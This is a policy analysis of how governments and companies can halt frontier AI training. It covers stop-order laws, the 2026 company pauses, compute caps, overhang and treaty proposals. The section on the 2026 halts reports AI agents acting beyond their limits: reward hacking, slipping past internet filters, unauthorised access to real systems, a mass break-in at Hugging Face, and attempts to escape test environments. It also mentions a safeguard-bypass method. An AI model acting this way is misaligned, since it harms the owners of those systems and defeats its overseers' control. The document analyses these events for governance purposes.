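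Under Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider could comply by taking the model off the European market while continuing to train it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves what is unacceptable.

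In the United States, Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, directs officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development of new models. Congress could still create such a requirement, but officials can't use this order to block or halt a run.

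California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. Operators of computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would shut down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

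Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to act after a defined kind of incident. Developers would have to be able to stop inference, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. After a stop order, they would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Most of these measures concern models in use, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover a model still in training. SB 1047 clearly covered training but left the decision to shut down mainly to the developer.

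Deciding what evidence justifies a stop is also harder for a training run than for a product. Vietnam's authorities can act after a serious incident, and Korea's science ministry can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties only after an investigation. A run could become dangerous before it has harmed anyone, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Incident reports may arrive too late to affect the run. The example run would perform 2×10^25 FLOP in the 72 hours that New York will allow for reporting most critical incidents, and 10^26 FLOP in the 15 days that California allows.

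Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded and he partly checked. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, he judged that a stop was possible but that the law for it was missing (506 incidents) or the technology was (126). For autonomous systems, the technology was missing more often (30 incidents) than the law (5).

A training run seems closer to the larger group, because its operator can stop it but few laws let anyone else require the operator to do so. The comparison is loose, though, because most of the incidents involved systems already in use, and 23 of the 30 technical gaps among autonomous systems involved vehicles or robots. The overall result also depends heavily on how Perez classified harms such as deepfakes.

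Without a public power to halt training, companies follow their own policies. OpenAI's policy is to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" risk level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed in two of its three scenarios about competitors. Each company judges for itself whether its policy requires it to act.

The forty instruments also do not specify who may allow a stopped system to resume, or on what evidence. A developer under a government order could therefore pay for idle chips without knowing what it had to prove to restart them. A company that pauses voluntarily decides for itself when to resume.

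### Withdrawing a released model

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market without stopping any training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 publicly on 9 June and gave a small group of organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both for foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

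The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. After training a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the method, Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. If the directive had covered an unfinished model, it might have disrupted training by barring foreign staff from working on the model, but it would not have required the run to stop.

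Withdrawing a model affects customers and revenue immediately, whereas halting a run delays a product that nobody is using yet. Withdrawal could speed up training, because the chips that served the model can be used for the next run. Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls every copy of the weights, because a developer that has published them can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

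### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced several halts in 2026, but only some of them involved a run that had already begun.

| Kind of halt | Developer and date | What it halted | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run stopped | Anthropic, February | Mythos Preview training, which it rolled back | Reward hacking | — |
| Run stopped | OpenAI, September | One run, followed by a wider pause | An agent got past internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards |
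| Training type paused | Anthropic, April | Production RL environments | — | — |
| Training type paused | Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Unauthorised actions during tests | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Training type paused | OpenAI, August | RL on models intended for deployment | Time to strengthen security and monitoring | Two weeks |
| Start postponed | OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run | The same security work | Until 28 August |
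| Start postponed | Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks |

The clearest case of a stopped run is OpenAI's. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

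OpenAI's wording is unclear about whether "with tool-use" applied to training as well as inference. If it did, ordinary pretraining, in which the model uses no tools, could have continued.

In February, Anthropic instead rolled a run back to an earlier checkpoint and discarded the training done since. It did so after discovering reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task as intended. A rollback wastes more computation than a pause of the same length, but it can remove unwanted behaviour that the later training introduced.

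Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's summer training pause to two sets of events. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

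Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks, according to OODA Loop. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained suspended pending manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features.

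ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes a new system that detects a model's attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts staff. The system contains this behaviour but doesn't remove it. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It also said it was still fixing or removing environments that encouraged such behaviour, so training had resumed before the company had solved the underlying problem.

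In July, during an internal test, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in August on reinforcement learning (RL) for models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. That description doesn't cover pretraining or RL on research models.

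Earlier in August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments. Perez notes that development continued, so OpenAI restricted how staff could work with the model but did not halt its training.

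When OpenAI announced its two-week RL pause on 18 August, its largest planned frontier run was also on hold. That hold ended on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). The word "planned" suggests that the run had not begun, so the hold probably postponed its start.

Anthropic's delay is easier to classify because the run had not started. On 30 November its chief executive announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, but its title wrongly calls the delay a pause. In the essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not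 build AI safely.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and it might extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

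UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that research and development continued on a smaller scale during the delay. Anthropic had separately postponed some releases and delayed the full internal use of an advanced model, neither of which halts training. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

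### Checking that a company has paused

Outsiders had little way to check any of these halts. Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze became public only when the company disclosed them at the end of August. A developer that moves its chips to other work may draw as much power as before, so even close monitoring of a data centre's electricity could miss a pause.

It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic's postponed start changed its plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a false claim, since Amodei had made it so publicly. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors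 evidently didn't see the delay as a serious setback, though other parts of the essay or unrelated news could have moved the price.

Independent researchers can learn more if a company gives them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic planned to work with it on a review of the Claude incidents. But a review of an incident doesn't show whether training stopped afterwards.

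Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. In his September proposal, Amodei promised them the same kind of access as employees, but according to the newsletter thezvi, they have less in practice, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

An evaluator with access to a cluster's job records could fairly easily confirm that a particular run had stopped. To verify Anthropic's delay, the evaluator would also need the company's earlier training schedule, to check whether the run had been due to start in November.

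## How each kind of control changes with time

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, so a compute cap blocks fewer capabilities as it ages unless someone changes it. A stop order doesn't weaken in this way because it applies to a particular run, but officials would have to watch more developers as dangerous runs needed less compute. Lifting a restriction could also let developers suddenly use chips they had gathered while it was in force.

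### How fast methods improve

If methods improve threefold a year, a developer can match today's result next year with a third of the compute. Barnett puts the published estimates of this rate at between 3 and 60 times a year. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others is near the bottom of that range, with a threefold improvement each year in pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a threefold estimate based on the prices of open models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times.

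Newer data gives higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses only models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on Artificial Analysis's index, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then measures how quickly that compute fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

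These figures differ partly because the threefold estimate from 2024 leaves out post-training, which has since become a large source of improvement. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the compute.

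Scher also measures how soon anyone can catch up by repeating an existing result with less compute. This is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows the result is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models that had learned from stronger ones.

The data is also thin, so a few models can change an estimate greatly. Scher's results for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, a drop too large to reflect a week's improvement in methods. A critic in the comments argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 accounted for the whole result. When Scher excluded both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still thought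 the method overstated progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests, but forecast a nearly 13-fold fall in required compute over the next year.

Scher's own best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. The review published by Epoch AI estimates about 10-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

### When a capability fits under a cap

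Suppose a capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and a government forbids training runs above 10^26. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a developer can reach the capability legally after

years = log(10^27 ÷ 10^26) ÷ log(g)

At threefold a year, this is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. A lower cap lasts longer.

| Yearly improvement | Cap of 10^26 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP |
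|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A cap might last longer than this if progress in methods depends on ever larger runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to find where past gains came from. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Most of the later changes they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale.

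The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger runs, so some gains that look like new discoveries may come from using the same few discoveries at larger scale. A cap would stop compute from growing, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that, on this account, past gains would have been much smaller without that growth.

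This is encouraging for anyone who favours a cap, but the evidence is weak. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the results for 10^23 are extrapolations. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

### Leaving a margin below the danger

A government that wants to keep a capability out of reach for L years needs a cap well below the compute that the capability takes today:

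cap = compute needed today ÷ g^L

If the capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and the government wants three years before training runs under the cap can reach it, the cap should be about 3.7×10^25 FLOP with threefold annual progress, 4.6×10^24 with sixfold and 4.6×10^21 with 60-fold. The assumed rate of progress alone makes the highest cap 8,000 times the lowest.

The starting figure is also uncertain because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. A government could keep its margin by lowering the cap each year, but each reduction would bring more developers under the rule, including some whose planned runs were legal when they bought their chips.

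### Leaders use the same methods

Better training methods let more developers match today's frontier models, but they also advance the frontier. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a newcomer limited to 10^26 FLOP can match a leader's current 10^27 FLOP model in 2.1 years. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year over that time, its runs will be 29 times as large. Because methods will also be ten times as efficient, the leader's new run will be equivalent to one using 290 times its current compute with today's methods.

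After 2.1 years, the shortage of compute no longer protects a government that is worried about what the newcomer's model can do. It has not weakened as a barrier to competing at the frontier, because the newcomer is further behind than when it started.

A cap that applied to everyone would narrow the gap, because the leader's runs could be no larger than the newcomer's. The leader could still spend more on experiments and find better methods, since a cap on single runs doesn't limit total research. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past progress in methods has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. A cap would remove part of that advantage.

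### Distillation, open weights and inference

Distillation can give a follower several years' worth of algorithmic progress at once. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would take a little over three years to produce the same saving. Both models were small by today's standards, so a frontier developer can't count on saving as much.

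The 3 percent also leaves out the training of the larger model, which has to come first. Distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper, as it has for Chinese laboratories, and does much less to create new ones. Scher's catch-up rates come from years when leading developers kept producing better models for others to learn from. Under a worldwide cap, they would stop doing so, and followers might catch up more slowly once they had learned what they could from the older models.

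Publishing a model's weights saves others even more, because they don't have to train the model and need only a few chips to run it. The draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training wouldn't prevent much adaptation. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit allows further training with 1 percent of the original compute, about what developers typically used for fine-tuning in 2024.

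A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds. Scher compares two Chinese models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher on tests. But it wrote so much more while reasoning that it cost more to run. Some of the saving in training was therefore offset by more inference, which a training cap doesn't count.

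If extra inference could make a permitted model dangerous, governments might have to monitor inference as well. Barnett adds that this may be manageable if dangerous uses need enough computation to require large clusters, because officials would already be monitoring those clusters.

### Training across several sites

Officials can enforce a cap only if they know which chips are working together. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and combine the results occasionally instead of after every batch, so the sites can work together over slower connections. Frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on these methods.

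Distributed training is a serious problem for a low compute cap but a minor one for a high cap. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. A cluster of 16 running at 40 percent of its top speed for 8.6 months performs about 1.4×10^23 FLOP. Even if such clusters lost no efficiency by working apart, a developer would need almost 7,000 of them to perform 10^27 FLOP in that time, but only seven to perform 10^24.

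Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it. Governments could also reduce the number of chips allowed in an unmonitored cluster or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. If they lowered the chip limit, they would have to track more owners and inspect more ordinary businesses and universities.

### Finding smaller sites

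Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a worldwide limit into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared sites. They conclude that the third task fails first as the threshold falls.

The computation in the table assumes 8.6 months at 40 percent of top speed.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Computation in one run | What is visible from outside |
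|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 9×10^25 FLOP | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 9×10^24 FLOP | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 9×10^23 FLOP | Little; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is close to the smallest site that could break a cap of 10^26 FLOP in a run of sensible length. To enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would need to find sites with only about 110 chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a government trying to keep that capability out of reach would have to lower the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in 2.6 years.

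There are also many more small sites to check than large ones. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary buildings use as much power as the smaller data centres.

The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if they combine images with sales records and informants. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is.

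The other two tasks depend less on the threshold. A stop order against a declared site works equally well under a low or high threshold, because officials can cut the power to a known site of any size. Controls on new chips also remain mostly effective, because only a handful of factories make the chips and their memory. Much depends on how early those controls begin, since inspectors may later have to find any chip sold before then.

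### Which changes governments could not reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new approaches to AI that need much less compute, and gains from inference
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of a model that can operate and spread without human help

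He uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to cover models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could help build a more dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify to help build one.

Six others are difficult to reverse, including distributed training, losing track of existing chips and society's growing dependence on AI. Elsewhere in the paper he says the wide spread of chips "might be effectively irreversible". The last four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections.

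These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some could be wrong. For instance, new approaches might need large clusters, which would leave existing controls in place. But governments almost certainly can't make researchers forget a published method or retrieve weights that thousands of people have copied. A stop order is therefore most useful before a dangerous model is finished.

Barnett finds no reliable sign that would warn a government it was about to pass a point of no return, and recommends acting early. Without such a sign, it is also hard to tell whether a restriction has come years too soon. His immediate proposals, such as tracking chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated, impose little enough burden to justify under that uncertainty, but a strict cap is much harder to justify on those grounds.

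### What happens when a restriction ends

An overhang is unused capacity that lets developers advance unusually fast once a restriction is lifted. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it by how much larger a training run the leading developers could quickly carry out if they were allowed to. Some opponents of a pause argue that an overhang would make the pause do more harm than good:

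1. During a pause in training, factories keep making chips and developers keep buying them.
2. When the pause ends, developers may use all those chips at once.
3. A much larger run produces a much more capable model, even if nobody has trained the sizes in between.
4. Capabilities therefore jump, and safety researchers and the public have less time to adjust than they would have had with steady progress.

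The size of the jump depends on whether chip production stops too. Suppose the largest cluster has 100,000 chips and leading clusters grow 2.5-fold a year. If only training pauses for a year, the cluster grows to 250,000 chips, and the 90-day run in the earlier example jumps from 6×10^26 to 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If chip production also stops for that year and a tenth of the chips fail, the cluster shrinks to 90,000 chips and can perform only 5.4×10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

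| Length of pause | Run size afterwards if only training stops | Run size afterwards if chip production also stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times the original | 0.9 times |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 0.8 times |
| 3 years | 16 times | 0.7 times |

If research continued during the pause, better methods would raise the figures in both columns. With a threefold improvement in methods, the run after a one-year pause would be worth 7.5 times the original in the first case and 2.7 times in the second. Stopping chip production also leaves the factories standing. If companies kept building new ones during the pause, production could restart at a higher rate than before.

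A cap on training compute can lose its effect even as an overhang of unused computing power builds up. Suppose the leading developers could perform 2.5×10^27 FLOP on the day a 10^26 FLOP cap began. If their capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, after three years they could train with about 390 times the compute the cap allowed. If training efficiency tripled each year over the same period, anyone under the cap could match a model that would have taken 2.7×10^27 FLOP at the start. The cap would no longer prevent anyone from matching the model the leaders could have trained on the first day, and lifting it would release far more computing power than it had initially held back.

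Short halts by single developers create very little overhang. If a cluster grows 2.5-fold a year, it gains about 4 percent in two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, and 11 percent in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay to its next model. Neither event will provide much evidence about the effects of a pause of several years.

### Objections to the overhang argument

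Chips might not keep accumulating during a pause in training. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) points out that AI is a major part of the market for advanced chips, so a pause would reduce demand and slow hardware improvement. This objection is weaker now. Inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and cloud companies have signed memory contracts that typically last five years, so a pause in training would leave much of that demand in place, at least until customers lost interest in ageing models.

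Restrictions also rarely end all at once. The coalition that won a temporary ban will usually try to extend it, and governments often replace a ban with milder rules. After a 1974 moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA, scientists resumed work under strict guidelines, some of which they later relaxed. But a restriction could end suddenly if a court struck it down, or if a government abandoned it after a foreign rival pulled ahead. *Cruxes for overhang* recommends deciding in advance what will follow a cap, such as gradual increases in the limit.

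Even with the chips and permission to use them, developers might not immediately reach the level they would have reached without a pause. *Cruxes for overhang* compares two possibilities for a one-year pause. Progress could resume at its former rate, leaving developers permanently a year behind, or they could catch up fully, so that the pause has no lasting effect. The essay places the truth somewhere in between, because developers learn from each run. A 10^28 FLOP run would go better if the same team had completed a 10^27 FLOP run the year before. A paused developer would also miss the revenue, investment and recruits that a better model would have brought.

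There is little historical evidence for a large jump. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and unusually fast growth followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engines continued to improve, and private buyers could eventually get jets. Once someone put a jet engine in a record-breaking car, speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the earlier trend before progress stopped again.

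Other possible examples of overhang fit less well. Optical cables and particle accelerators advanced in bursts, but the pauses came from technical difficulties, not outside restrictions. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Commenters on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* also discussed navies between the world wars. The American navy may have followed a somewhat similar pattern, but the other great powers' navies did not, and a navy's size depends more on international politics than on technology.

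One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical record, since few of the other technologies depended this much on a single input, one that a developer could stockpile and then use within weeks. Opponents of a pause sometimes overlook that, because of this dependence, a pause that also halted chip production would remove most of the overhang.

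## Proposals that combine entry limits with power to stop

Unused computing power builds up if governments halt training but let chip factories run. Closing only the factories lets developers keep using the chips they have. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to address one or both problems. The most ambitious is a treaty that could hold back frontier AI for decades, while one of the mildest would make a company wait two or three months before using a new model in its own research.

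| Proposal | Limit before a run begins | Power over a run under way | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No run above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | Officials can order a pause | Move to monitored sites |
| Chip-production moratorium | No new AI chips | None | Stay in use |
| Hardwired pause | No new chips that can train frontier models | None directly | Owners gradually retire them |
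| AI Futures Project's allocation rules | Small share of compute for training | A rule reserving all compute for customers would end the run | Stay in use, under quotas |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | Risk assessment | Officials can block training | No new rule |

### A treaty on training and research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits very low. At Grok 4's estimated price per FLOP, training runs costing as little as $10,000 would need approval, and those costing more than about $1 million would be banned. The treaty would therefore affect many universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories. Some well-known models are only slightly above the cap. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model,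 and they think too high a cap could be disastrous.

Owners could keep their chips, but any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would look for undeclared chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips, mainly to tell whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Later, chips that could report this themselves and resist tampering would reduce the need for visits.

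The cluster limit works better with the ban than with the approval rule. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to perform 10^22. Someone could therefore use unmonitored chips to carry out a run that needed approval.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods shrink the largest group of chips that governments can safely leave unmonitored. If methods improve threefold a year, that group would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would then have to consider home computers. A single discovery could also reduce the safe size suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

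Countries would therefore forbid research that led towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) or that undermined the inspections. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

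This ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because people can develop new ideas without a dedicated building or power connection. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Monitoring these people will become less useful as AI models do more of the research, and the treaty allows existing models to stay in use. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments will have to control inference too, which would be more intrusive.

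Leaving the chips in place also means that a country that abandoned the treaty could begin a frontier run almost at once. The developer with a million chips in the earlier example could finish one in 18 days. If governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain instead, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against dismantling them because it would also take away today's AI services.

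Even so, the treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would go without better general models, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments would gain the power to track researchers and supervise most large computing sites, and the United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. That reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, because anyone who doubts this would see little benefit in return for the new surveillance.

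The restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition for lifting them is a track record of several years in solving alignment problems, meaning problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign, so they also propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with information-sharing.

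### Closing the chip factories

Under the moratorium that Barnett and colleagues describe, governments would stop producing new AI chips worldwide. This would need far less inspection, but the basic plan has no way to halt a training run already under way.

Rival countries could check compliance without trusting each other, because satellite images and electricity use can show whether a chip factory has shut down. Barnett and colleagues consider the technology for this ready. They think it would still take significant work to inspect a factory that stays open and make sure it produces only permitted designs.

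The difference matters because these factories make much more than AI chips. In 2025 the four main AI chip designers used only about 10 percent of leading-edge wafers. A complete shutdown would be easy to verify but would also end the supply of new processors for phones and computers. If governments let the factories keep making those, inspectors would have to go inside. High-bandwidth memory might be a better target because nobody outside AI buys much of it, although its manufacturers also make ordinary memory.

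Barnett and colleagues suggest that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that this possibility could encourage rivals to cooperate. Because the factories are in several countries, that state would have to pressure the others by withholding equipment or by harsher means.

The plan also assumes that the chips already installed are not enough to build a dangerous model. Each delivery makes that assumption less likely to hold, and better training methods weaken it even after deliveries end.

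### Chips that can only run finished models

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in Mint for a "hardwired pause". They belong to an interdisciplinary research group that produced a report on the idea in 2026. Chip factories would stay open but switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Owners would retire their older chips as the new ones arrived. The professors don't describe an order to halt current runs, so a developer could presumably continue training until it had to give up its chips.

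They think such a pause could last a decade or more. Enforcement would rely on the few suppliers needed to make advanced chips. ASML's most advanced lithography machines, for example, would be hard to ship in secret, because each one fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Governments would also have to count existing chips and closely monitor the factories. Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use them openly for declared projects.

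The plan works only if people can't train new models on the permitted chips. The safest design builds the weights of one approved model into the circuits, where training can't change them. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because developers replace their best models so often. A ban on new models would remove that drawback.

A hardwired chip could still generate text for training another model through distillation. That model would have to be trained on different chips, so whether this worked would depend on how many of those chips were left. Hardwired weights are also permanent, so the chip's owner could add a filter, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, but could never correct faults in the model itself.

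Chips that can load different models are more useful, but preventing people from using them for training is much harder. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Training needs extra memory and fast links between chips, so a designer could cut back on both. But large models need them for inference too, since a single copy can fill several chips. Cutting back enough to prevent training might also keep the chips from running the largest models well.

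Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to block. Most of the work is inference, so a developer could do it on permitted chips and adjust the weights on a smaller number of hidden ones. Some training methods run the model many times with slightly different weights and move towards the versions that score best, without calculating corrections. These methods are very inefficient for large models, but they would work on any chip that let its owner change the weights.

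No independent test seems to have shown that a chip can run many different large models well while being useless for training. Barnett and colleagues think inference-only hardware still needs significant work before anyone could use it. Nvidia's H20 is much better suited to inference than to training, but a developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them. Hardwired chips therefore look workable, while programmable ones would probably just make training more expensive.

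Better training methods could also shorten the pause. The professors point out that training well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. But if the required compute fell threefold a year, a run that takes 200,000 chips today would take about 820 after five years and three or four after ten. The professors acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on this rate.

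They also warn that the companies behind the approved models could become monopolists. No newcomer could legally train a competing model, and a customer who had bought hardwired chips couldn't switch to another approved model without buying new hardware. Governments would probably have to regulate prices.

### Rules on how companies divide their compute

The United States could impose other limits at home without new hardware or a treaty. The simplest rule in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let AI companies use their computing power only to serve outside customers, leaving any chips that customers didn't need idle. Nobody could start a training run, and anyone with a run under way would have to stop, so the rule would act as both an entry limit and a stop order. The companies would keep their revenue from existing models, but they could still prepare training data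 for later, and their engineers could keep finding ways to make inference cheaper.

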